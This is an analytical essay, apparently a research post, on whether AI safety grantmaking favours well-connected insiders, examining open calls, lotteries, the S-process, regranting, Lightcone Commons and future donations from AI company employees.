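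Requiring references can effectively close an open call to outsiders. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit, went further and accepted only researchers whom established experts had nominated. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* attributes this to limited capacity to evaluate applicants. The program used $12 million from Open Philanthropy, and its listed recipients worked at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich. Nomination can therefore reach ordinary university researchers, but only those a nominator has heard of. Coefficient's governance call was open to anyone but generally preferred researchers who had a good record and worked with an established institution. The call suggested that applicants without such a record name advisers who had one.

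A funder could instead find a referee for each promising stranger, or accept a sample of work. If that took five hours for each of 100 shortlisted applicants, it would use about a quarter of one person's working year, which is little staff time for a $40 million call. Either option would have helped people like the LessWrong writer who was about to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund without knowing anyone to vouch for them.

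Caps on indirect costs create a problem for university researchers that most small nonprofits don't have. Suppose a professor needs $500,000 for salaries and computing, and the university normally adds 50 percent for buildings and administration. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call capped these indirect costs at 10 percent, so the university would receive $50,000 for them instead of $250,000, and the professor would have to persuade administrators to accept that. Open Philanthropy offered to structure some grants as donations, on which certain universities waive indirect costs. If it dropped the cap and every winner charged 50 percent, a $40 million budget would buy about $27 million of research instead of $36 million.

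Independent researchers are at a disadvantage when a call requires an institution. The British alignment call accepted only organizations and normally paid them monthly in arrears. Unlike a university, a new nonprofit with no money in the bank can't cover a month of salaries before the payment arrives.

### Rejections and published statistics

Unlike insiders, rejected outsiders usually can't ask a friend at the funder what went wrong, so they may repeat the same mistake or give up on the field. Coefficient promised to answer every first application to its governance call but didn't plan to give feedback in most cases.

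Even brief feedback delays more grantmaking than one might expect. Suppose a grantmaker directs $30 million in a year of 1,800 working hours, or about $17,000 an hour. Spending two minutes on each of 700 rejections would take 23 hours and delay nearly $400,000 in grants. This helps to explain why a funder short of grantmakers sends form letters. But the grantmaker could tick reasons on a list during review, such as "outside our scope", "plan unclear" or "good, but below the bar", and an assistant could pick the main one to send to each applicant. Applicants would then have a better idea of whether to look elsewhere or try again.

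Funders should also publish how many people applied, how many passed each stage and how many were new to the field. These figures are easiest to collect on the application form. Several open calls publish the basic counts.

| Call | Applications | Funded | Share funded | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | nearly 300 | 37 | about 12% | about $190,000 |
| UK systemic safety grants | over 300 | 20 | under 7% | at most £200,000 |
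| UK Alignment Project, 2025 | over 800 | 60 | about 7% | about £450,000 |
| Grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 6% | about $30,000 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, 2026 | over 100 | 8 | under 8% | $16,500 |

The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Lightcone Infrastructure runs, supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people. A scientist with no ties should expect to lose most of these competitions, so a rejection is poor evidence of favoritism. The counts also don't show whether the winners were outsiders, so we have to look at who they were.

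### Who won the early calls

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, ran the first formal call for AI safety research with about $6 million from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy helped review the applications and added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015).

The winners included both mainstream academics and people from the existing AI safety field. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State worked on detecting unfamiliar situations. Other projects dealt with economics and autonomous weapons. MIRI also won a grant, as did Paul Christiano, who later advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had favored neither group, but it was not a neutral judge, since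 it had joined the process and helped to fund it.

The personal ties were extensive. Daniel Dewey, who helped administer the call from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was a friend and former coworker of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decisions. Five applicants had worked at or been associated with the same institute, and MIRI and the Centre for Effective Altruism each had two proposals in the call. An open call makes people with such ties compete with hundreds of others, though the ties remain.

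Some strong outsiders from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and deep learning was somewhat underrepresented among the winners. Open Philanthropy didn't get to ask those who withdrew why, but it suspected that the small budgets and long proposals had contributed. The organizers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy that the money might not be worth the effort. Others were unsure which topics qualified, or when to negotiate the 15 percent limit on overhead with their universities. Open Philanthropy decided to have people from the relevant academic field check its future messages to applicants.

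In October 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for alignment projects that used deep learning, offering up to $1 million over two years. In November 2023 it opened two more calls, one for tests of how well AI agents do realistic jobs and one for studies of how language models affect the world. Outsiders can look up individual grants from these years, but they can't compare the winners with the rejected applicants.

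In the area of the 2023 testing call, Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon $547,452 for Graham Neubig's work on testing AI agents on the web-based tasks of software engineers, managers and accountants. Neubig had made his career in language processing, not AI safety, but he had the skills for the job. He had also co-founded a company that builds software agents. People can learn from a good test what agents are capable of, but developers can also use it to improve them. A funder worried about this has reason to consider an applicant's aims as well as their ability, and that is the respectable argument for selecting on value alignment.

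### New to AI safety, but not to academia

Public agencies and science foundations have funded many people from outside the EA and rationalist circles. Seventeen of the 20 British systemic safety grants went to teams that included a university, among them Coventry and Ulster as well as Oxford and Cambridge. None of the winning organizations is on the lists of community organizations used earlier to code grants, although a careful coder would also check each project leader's career. The program covered topics such as misinformation, operators' skills and AI in telecom networks. Outsiders may have done well partly because the program asked for work that community funders rarely support.

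The British alignment call is a better comparison because it was for research that those funders do support. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three winning projects. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying rules and incentives for controlling AI. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. The institute picked these examples to show the range of its portfolio, so we can't infer from them what share of the 60 were newcomers, but they show that accomplished people from other fields will apply when a funder asks them.

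Professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford are outsiders only in the sense that they lack ties to the AI safety network. They have reputations that reviewers recognize, assistants who can help with forms and universities that can wait for payment. A call that asks for five earlier publications suits them well, but it may do little for a self-taught programmer in Nairobi who has neither friends in Berkeley nor a post at a famous university. Open calls can thus replace the advantage of personal connections with that of academic reputation, though people can at least earn an academic reputation without moving to a particular city.

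Advisers and grantees can overlap in academic networks too. The third featured winner, LawZero, is a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also sits on the program's advisory board, according to Schmidt Sciences, one of the program's funders. The board guides "strategy and vision", which may not include choosing grantees, and Bengio is eminent enough that LawZero would be a plausible winner anywhere. Still, a statement on whether Bengio took part in the decision would have resolved the question.

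Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announces 27 projects. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* reports that one winner was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who also sits on OpenAI's board. Schmidt's advisers now include Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, and JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. So even a foundation that focuses on universities gets some of its advice from the network that critics worry about.

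Open Philanthropy has also helped pay for a call it didn't run, giving NSF $5 million for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, and ExecutiveGov counted 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each. This is a cheap way for a private funder to reach academics through a body they already know, but the funder gives up much of its control over topics and over which applicants win.

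### What the 2025 technical call changed

Before the 2025 call, Open Philanthropy's staff doubted that they were missing much. Favaloro, who was setting up a new technical grantmaking team there, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited the work. He added that when staff looked for missed opportunities, they were somewhat surprised by "how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found.

The next year, technical safety giving more than tripled from $46 million to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) partly credits the call. The call's initial budget was only $40 million, so demand was much larger than the earlier search had suggested. Critics can reasonably take this as a sign that a funder can't find everyone worth funding by asking around.

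But Open Philanthropy had also hired more grantmakers and simplified approvals, and better AI models had made safety experiments easier. The $157 million is the team's total for the year, so it may include renewals and other grants that never went through the call. The letter doesn't include the number of applicants or the share of money that went to newcomers. Outsiders can't reconstruct the list of winners from Coefficient's main AI fund either. It lists only 189 grants for 2025, across all kinds of AI work, so some of the technical team's grants are probably missing or filed elsewhere.

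This is the largest call that Coefficient has run for technical safety, and it openly invited people new to the subject. The most useful missing record in the debate over open calls is how many of its applicants and winners had worked on AI safety before. If Coefficient published those numbers, we would know much more about whether the call's openness worked.

### Which calls remain in late 2026

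By November 2026, Coefficient no longer had a dedicated call for technical safety or AI governance. Manifund lists two remaining calls. One covers capacity-building, Coefficient's term for work that includes training, mentorship, coworking spaces and media. The other covers programs and events on global catastrophic risks, effective altruism and related topics. The capacity-building team also accepts general applications for work that fits its goals. These calls mostly fund efforts to enlarge the field, and people already in it are the most likely to have such plans.

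Coefficient still runs some open calls. Its biosecurity team opened one in 2026, and *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* says the first form is at most 500 words. Coefficient closed the governance call to free staff for headhunting, but said it would probably run more open calls later. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* adds that Coefficient hadn't received good applications for many of the gaps it considered critical.

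That is a good reason to recruit founders for particular projects, but it assumes the funder knows what the field needs. The CEO's letter warns against the "strategic funder" trap of believing that Coefficient has all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes a similar case for open applications, which it says turn up "projects nobody thought to ask for". Headhunting works best for gaps that staff can already describe, so funders need applications from people they don't know to find ideas their staff haven't had.

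Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched on September 9, 2026, combines the two. It's a public call for people to start AI safety organizations, with a list of ideas that Coefficient wants to fund. New organizations can get $200,000 to $2 million at first, then up to $20 million, and eventually $200 million or more. The call has no deadline, though Coefficient may stop taking submissions if too many arrive.

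Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also describes talent scouts, a bounty for referring successful founders, and more direct outreach. Whether the scouts help outsiders depends on whom Coefficient chooses. Scouts who know biotech founders or civil servants could reach people who would never read Coefficient's website, but those who mostly know people in Berkeley would widen the existing network's advantage, and the bounty would pay them for it. When it announced the project, Coefficient singled out employees of leading AI companies as people who could do more good by starting something new. These employees may be outsiders to effective altruism, but many work within a few miles of the people who would fund them.

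Coefficient could make Tailwind much easier to judge by reporting how many founders came through each route (the public form, scouts, referrals and its own outreach) and how each group fared. If nearly all the money went to people whom staff or scouts had approached, the public form would do little to open the program to outsiders.

Tailwind also doesn't suit a professor who wants to spend $400,000 on research and keep their job. Coefficient's career funding, which covers smaller sums, moved to BlueDot Impact on September 4, 2026. BlueDot's rapid grants are for up to $20,000. Applying takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. Its career transition grants go up to $200,000, with a 45-minute form and an average wait of 12 days. Strangers can apply to these programs with little effort, and a $5,000 grant can serve as a trial that lets a funder learn about them. But BlueDot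 also trains people for the field, so many of its applicants may have just taken its courses.

Other routes for researchers are narrower or uncertain:

- The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers started in September 2026, accepts a proposal of one to three pages from people anywhere and at any career stage.
- The Mercor AI Safety Fund has $5 million for researchers at institutions in the United States and Britain.
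- AI Forge, a program of NSF and the US defense research agency DARPA, offers about $1.5 million per award but takes only American universities, with abstracts due on November 6.
- Schmidt Sciences had closed all three of its 2026 AI safety calls and hadn't announced any winners by November 1, though it had promised two sets of decisions by the summer.

One of Schmidt's three calls, on the safety of interacting AI systems, was open to researchers worldwide, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The British program has stalled, at least for now. Its announcement of the first winners promised another round in summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar program was unlikely that year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is winding down a fund whose calls supported groups as different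 as Apollo Research and the California Institute of Technology, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Unpredictable calls are a barrier to outsiders. A professor may need a year to interest a doctoral student in AI safety, find a collaborator and draft a plan. If the call has closed by then, the work is wasted. People who talk to funders every month can adjust their plans, but outsiders have to guess whether a call will still be open. A funder could help by announcing a call, even a small one, on the same date each year.

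### Drawing lots

In 2023, the anonymous critics ConcernedEAs proposed that EA funders give out some of their money by lottery after removing the worst proposals. In a typical partial lottery, reviewers first reject proposals that are weak or could do harm. They may fund a few outstanding ones directly, then draw lots among the rest until the money runs out.

Drawing lots prevents friendship from deciding close cases. In the invented round of 1,000 applicants, the fund chose 52 of the 80 strong proposals from insiders and 24 of the 60 from outsiders. If it had drawn those 76 grants at random from all 140 strong proposals, outsiders would have won about 33 on average. A critic of the funder who passed the screening would also have the same chance as everyone else in the draw, which could make people less afraid to speak. But reviewers decide who enters the draw, so a lottery can't help outsiders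 whom they wrongly screen out.

Several public funders have used lotteries to award grants. In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots among proposals that assessors consider workable and potentially transformative, with the winners receiving Explorer Grants of NZ$150,000 each. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its evaluators can't choose between proposals close to the cut-off. Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded research grants of up to £10,000 by lottery among applications that meet its quality standard. It extended the trial after reporting that the grants went to a wider range of researchers and institutions.

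Applicants seem most willing to accept lotteries for unusual, risky research. In a 2020 survey by Liu and colleagues, 63 percent of responding applicants to the New Zealand scheme supported random selection for Explorer Grants and 25 percent opposed it. For other types of grant, 40 percent were in favor and 37 percent against. Only 126 of the 325 people invited replied, and support was higher among those who had won. Most respondents also said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, so lotteries probably don't save applicants much work. These experiences are better evidence about fairness and acceptance than about whether the research improved.

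The main objection to a lottery is that it ignores what reviewers know, which matters most when quality varies widely. Suppose 40 proposals compete for ten grants. If their values are spread evenly between 9 and 11 units, a lottery produces about 100 units on average, and perfect reviewers would produce about 108. Now suppose four proposals are worth 100 units each and the other 36 are worth 5 each. A lottery funds one of the top four on average and produces 145 units. Reviewers who can identify two of the four would produce 240, so the lottery produces about 40 percent less.

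Hits-based funders believe they are in the second situation. If they are right, they should use a lottery only where their reviewers do no better than chance at spotting hits. That may be the case more often than they think. The weakest NIH committees in Li's study did no better than chance, and a funder that has never checked its reviewers' scores against results can't know whether its own reviewers do any better.

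Lotteries raise two further problems in AI safety. Some projects could do harm, for example by making dangerous AI abilities easier to copy, so the screening would have to be stricter than for history or medicine. Chatbots also make it easy to enter many passable proposals, so a fund would have to allow one entry per person and check that each applicant exists and can do the work. This would use up some of the staff time a lottery is supposed to save.

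A small lottery could still help a funder measure the effect of its grants, which it can't do with ordinary selection. Only luck separates winners from losers among the proposals in the draw, so any consistent difference in their later work is probably due to the money. The funder could also record its reviewers' favorites before the draw and later check whether the favorites that won did better than the other winners. If they did, the funder would have reason to give the reviewers' judgment more weight next time. Twenty grants of $50,000 would cost $1 million, most of which would pay for research that had already passed review. The funder would need several rounds to detect anything but a large difference, and someone would have to keep track of the applicants who lost.

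## Spreading decisions over more funders and evaluators

A lottery limits reviewers' discretion in close cases, but the same reviewers still choose who enters the draw. A funder can instead let more people direct its money, each using their own judgment, so that an applicant rejected by one can still be funded by another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund works this way, and regranting programs and the new platform Lightcone Commons are variations on the idea.

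### Following the most enthusiastic judge

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its judges recommenders and its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The steps below are from its 2021 round. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the core process has stayed the same, apart from a new screening stage.

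1. The donor picks the recommenders. Jaan Tallinn looked for a mix of outlooks and of new and returning people, and left part of the choice to chance.
2. Recommenders read the list of applicants and declare conflicts of interest, and the group votes on each one. A recommender with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but can't otherwise join the discussion or direct money to them.
3. For each applicant, recommenders state how valuable the first dollar would be, how many dollars would be useful at all, and how quickly the value falls in between.
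4. They investigate, meet several times to argue, and revise their numbers.
5. The donor decides how much money each recommender will direct. Software then gives the recommenders turns, and each turn puts $1,000 where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct $200,000 in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much each of them values the next $100,000.

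| Next $100,000 | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known laboratory, first | 10 | 6 |
| Well-known laboratory, second | 8 | 5 |
| Well-known laboratory, third | 6 | 3 |
| Well-known laboratory, fourth | 4 | 1 |
| Unknown researcher, first | 0 | 9 |
| Unknown researcher, second | 0 | 4 |

Ana gives the first $100,000 to the laboratory, and Ben gives the next $100,000 to the researcher. Ana then gives the laboratory a second $100,000. Ben values a third $100,000 for the laboratory at 3 and a second for the researcher at 4, so he picks the researcher again, and each applicant ends up with $200,000. If the fund had averaged Ana's and Ben's values, the laboratory would have received $300,000 and the researcher $100,000. If both recommenders had to approve every grant, the researcher would have received nothing.

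An applicant with no connections therefore needs to convince only one recommender. The same is true of a recommender's friend, because other recommenders can still fund an applicant when one has a conflict of interest. In 2025, two of the six recommenders on the fund's Main Track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI. MIRI received recommendations for only $46,000 on the Main Track but $1,561,000 on a separate Freedom Track, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The conflict rule probably explains part of that gap. Turn-taking may explain some of the rest, since recommenders have less reason to support a project that others have already funded.

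Knowing how the software works also gives applicants an advantage. Its default setting in 2021 made the value of each additional dollar fall in a straight line, reaching zero at the last dollar the applicant could use. If an applicant could use exactly $200,000, the last few thousand dollars counted for almost nothing. But if the same applicant made a plausible case for $400,000, the 200,000th dollar counted for half as much as the first. An applicant who knew a former recommender could easily learn to ask for more.

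The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to make its judges more varied. In 2024 it created a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, with separate recommenders who focus on those values, according to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026). The tracks have produced different recommendations. In 2025 a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University received a recommendation of $170,000, all of it from the Fairness Track. SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, received $1,423,000 from the Main Track, $77,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Fairness Track.

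But the donor decides how much money each recommender directs, and can recruit people with unusual views while giving them little to spend. In 2025, the three Fairness Track recommenders directed $1.8 million, about 5 percent of the total, while the three on the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million.

### The 2026 round and its disputes

In its 2026 main round, the fund recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, according to Manifund. It had expected to recommend at most $28 million. Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder and is paying for almost half, so the fund no longer relies on Tallinn for nearly all of its money. The Future of Life Institute had also joined Tallinn for a round in 2023.

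The recommenders were short of time. They had about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before, and the fund had asked them for 30 hours of work. They had to form opinions on at least 50 applications, which left at most 36 minutes for each, with no time for meetings. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one recommender wrote that they had probably read no application in full and that recommenders often worked from AI summaries. Mowshowitz was more positive about the fund but agreed that the process "was clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. When time is this short, relying on a familiar name saves work, and a mistake in a shared summary can mislead several recommenders at once.

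The same critic thought many recommenders lacked experience and didn't know what full-time grantmakers know about particular organizations. This is a drawback of bringing in people from outside the big foundations. Even so, the critic guessed that the fund's grants achieved over half of what a better system could have with the same budget, and credited the process with keeping donors from giving any one person too much power.

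A more serious dispute was over who could stop a grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it declined some applications that evaluators had recommended. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

SFC invited outside organizations to form an advisory panel for contested proposals. They reviewed 30 to 35 proposed grants and could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. SFC at first told recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls this a miscommunication and says that the opinions aren't binding.

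Nine organizations took part, and four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, Berkeley's AI safety center, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. SFC chose organizations it had worked with or recommended for funding, so an established grantee might comment on a newcomer that competes with it for money. SFC shares individual answers only with its staff and the funders, so a rejected applicant can't check whether the panelists were fair, though this doesn't show that any of them acted unfairly.

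SFC had good reason to want a check. If 12 judges each have an independent 5 percent chance of mistakenly favoring a harmful project strongly, the chance that at least one will is 46 percent. A process that needs only one enthusiastic judge helps applicants the funders don't know, but it is bad at stopping dangerous projects. A veto gives power back to a small group, though, so it should cover only harm, and the group should have to explain each veto to the applicant.

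The disputes also give a little evidence about whether people dare to criticize funders. Another recommender commented that the fund had suggested they wait to write about their main concern until it settled its policy in September. But *SFF is very suboptimal* publicly criticized the fund before it had announced that year's grants.

### Giving individuals their own budgets

Regranting spreads decisions further by giving individuals budgets they can spend without persuading a committee. This protects an applicant against one grantmaker's poor judgment, but not against the donor's failure. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave such budgets to people outside its staff, who could find projects that the staff had never heard of. But all their money came from one source, and it disappeared when FTX collapsed.

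The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads decisions through its Speculation Grants program, in which about 40 people can each give away roughly $400,000 to $500,000 quickly. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the program started. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, according to SFC's reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*. One of these grants also guarantees an applicant a place in the main round, so the 40 people control the usual route into that round.

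How much this helps a stranger depends on how similar the 40 are. Suppose all of them read an application, and each has a 3 percent chance of backing it. The applicant has a 70 percent chance of finding at least one supporter if they judge independently, but only a 3 percent chance if they always reach the same decision.

Manifund publishes each regrantor's choices and often their reasons, so outsiders can see where the regrantors agree. By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. In the budget cycle that began in spring 2025, regrantors gave about $2 million, more than half of it to eight projects. Five regrantors gave Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, a total of $365,000. One of the five, Neel Nanda, had asked Forethought to apply.

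Regrantors' published reasons show that they rely on people they know, so five supporters may not be five independent opinions. Joel Becker, who gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney, wrote that colleagues had influenced his view "extremely heavily". Another regrantor had asked several trusted people about a project and heard only good things. This can be a sensible way to use $50,000 quickly, but regrantors can also pass along one another's mistakes.

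The best argument for regranting is that it can fund projects at the very start. Timaeus, now part of Resolution, started mostly on Manifund regrants, long before Coefficient Giving made its $160 million grant. Lyptus, which is thousands of miles from Berkeley, needed only one enthusiastic regrantor to get funded.

### Lightcone Commons and the end of an older fund

Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to offer the S-process to more donors. A donor can follow one or more evaluators, bring their own evaluator, or choose projects directly. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one is giving away $10 million and another $5 million, the first pays $200,000 of a $300,000 grant and the second pays $100,000. Nobody can block another donor's grant, according to *Lightcone Commons*.

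Several features should help outsiders. The form has only four required sections, evaluators can recommend people who never applied, and one application reaches every participating donor. Evaluators can also skip subjects they don't know, so they should have more time for the rest.

At launch, Habryka expected a first round of $15 million to $25 million. By November 1, the platform expected the round to grant about $45 million, and Lightcone Commons has since announced that the grants are final. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz about $5 million.

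Many of the 15 evaluators are well-known rationalists, including Habryka, Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander and Mowshowitz were also recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Soares and Habryka have been recommenders in other years. Richard Ngo, another evaluator, is a Manifund regrantor. An applicant rejected by one of these programs may therefore encounter some of the same people when applying to another.

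Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct, so one who directs $3 million earns $60,000. The fee pays for careful work that volunteers may not have time to do. But evaluators earn more when more donors trust them, and donors may find it easiest to trust people who share their outlook.

While this platform was starting, the older Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026. One reason was that it had found it hard, as part of a larger institution, to make grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. Of the roughly $3.7 million it had left, about $2.8 million was to go to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone's first round, and $0.9 million to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

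Caleb Parikh, who headed the old fund, also advises the new one, and both he and the new fund's head, Lowe Lundin, are Lightcone evaluators. The new fund has a full-time head, which should help it answer strangers faster. But because the funds share people, an applicant can now get fewer separate opinions than there are funds to write to.

### Do fifteen judges count as fifteen?

Adding judges, like adding references, improves a decision mainly when they make different mistakes. If n judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, averaging their opinions is as informative as averaging this many fully independent ones:

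effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When r is 0, every judge counts in full, and when r is 1, the judges all make the same mistakes and together count as one. The values of r in the table are illustrations, not estimates for any real group of judges.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 5 judges | 15 judges | 30 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
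| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Fifteen judges count as about six independent judges if the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.1, but only about two if it is 0.5. Five judges with different blind spots (r = 0.1) count as nearly twice as many independent judges as 30 who share many of them (r = 0.5). A platform that wants independent opinions should therefore care much more about whom it adds than about how many.

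The S-process doesn't average recommenders' opinions, apart from a simulated "mean recommender" that directed about a tenth of the money in 2025, so one recommender's support can be enough to get an applicant funded. Correlation between recommenders still matters, because those with the same blind spots will all overlook the same unfamiliar applicant.

Nobody outside these programs knows r. The tracks' different choices in 2025 suggest that the fund's judges are far from identical. But in 2021 most of the $9.6 million the fund allocated went to organizations with explicit EA branding in their applications, although the fund had no formal connection to the movement. Judges also change one another's minds. In 2026 one recommender's numbers implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender revised some of those numbers after another judge, who wrote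 *SFF is very suboptimal*, objected. The correction may well have been right, but if the more confident judge had been wrong, both would have made the same mistake.

The fund could estimate r from the numbers its recommenders enter, but it would also need to look at results. Agreement alone is weak evidence of shared errors, because two perfect judges would also agree on everything. The fund would need to check whether the judges who overrated one failed project also overrated the others. To do this, it would have to record scores before any discussion and then wait a few years.

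### Where the funders disagree

The network is not a single bloc. In 2024 Good Ventures, the largest funder, withdrew from some rationalist projects and several other causes. This ended its support for some of the best-connected people in the field, which counts against the claim that the main funders simply look after their friends.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, is at the center of rationalist life in Berkeley. Yet a regrantor who gave it $50,000 in December 2025 wrote that it "tends to have a harder time getting funding from the usual suspects", and another said that many of the usual funders were closed to it. According to a footnote in *SFF is very suboptimal*, Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to skip the organizations it fully funds and support good projects it won't fund. So when the Survival and Flourishing Fund backs a project, it may be disagreeing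 with Good Ventures or deliberately filling a gap.

I think this is strong evidence against a single coordinated circle, but weaker evidence that outsiders get a fair chance. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone, and four Manifund regrantors gave it $135,000 between June 2025 and January 2026. One of the regrantors disclosed that their employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. A laboratory that none of these people knew would have had a much harder time replacing Good Ventures' funding.

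The withdrawal also shows how much depends on one couple. Moskovitz and Tuna could end their support for whole causes at once, no matter how many grantmakers had judged the work worth funding. The break was not complete, since two years later Moskovitz was putting money into Lightcone Commons, where several leading rationalists now advise on how to spend it.

### Money from AI companies

The next large donors may come from the AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, and the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a possible $40 billion a year in donations depends on two stock-market listings. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, it would be $2 billion a year, more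 than Manifund expects the 13 funders it tracks to give in total in 2026.

New donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but they wouldn't necessarily bring in new evaluators. Suppose ten Anthropic employees each give $50 million and all divide their money equally among the same three evaluators, who choose the grants. An applicant would then have only three people to convince, and the concentration index would be 0.1 if we count donors but 0.33 if we count evaluators.

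Busy donors are likely to rely on advisers in this way. Mowshowitz expects that, by default, many will choose safe, familiar grantees or give their money to cautious organizations that make "correlated mistakes". As a Lightcone evaluator, Mowshowitz has an interest in offering an alternative, but the worry is reasonable. Habryka says many philanthropists ask relatives or old friends to manage their giving. For Anthropic's founders and early staff, some of those people already work in AI safety. Daniela Amodei, for example, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy.

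Money from AI companies could also discourage researchers from criticizing them. A researcher who tests Anthropic's models might hesitate to publish harsh results if Anthropic's founders fund the laboratory. Even if the donors would tolerate criticism, the researcher might still worry, as applicants to Open Philanthropy did. Astralis avoids this problem by taking no money from major AI companies or their employees. It pools donations from more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of them dominant, according to Manifund. If most new money comes from AI company employees, funds like this will become more valuable to researchers who criticize the companies.

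The OpenAI Foundation could bring in evaluators from a different network. In July 2026 it hired Michael Belinsky, who had funded university researchers while leading Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program. But all 15 jobs it was advertising in November were in San Francisco, where people are more likely to know the field's existing grantmakers.

A new donor who wanted to add an independent opinion could hire an evaluator whom no other AI safety funder uses, such as a retired program officer from a public science agency. The donor could give that person $20 million to distribute in grants and ask them to make their first choices before reading anyone else's evaluations. The evaluator would probably miss some good projects that insiders know about, but other funders are likely to support those.
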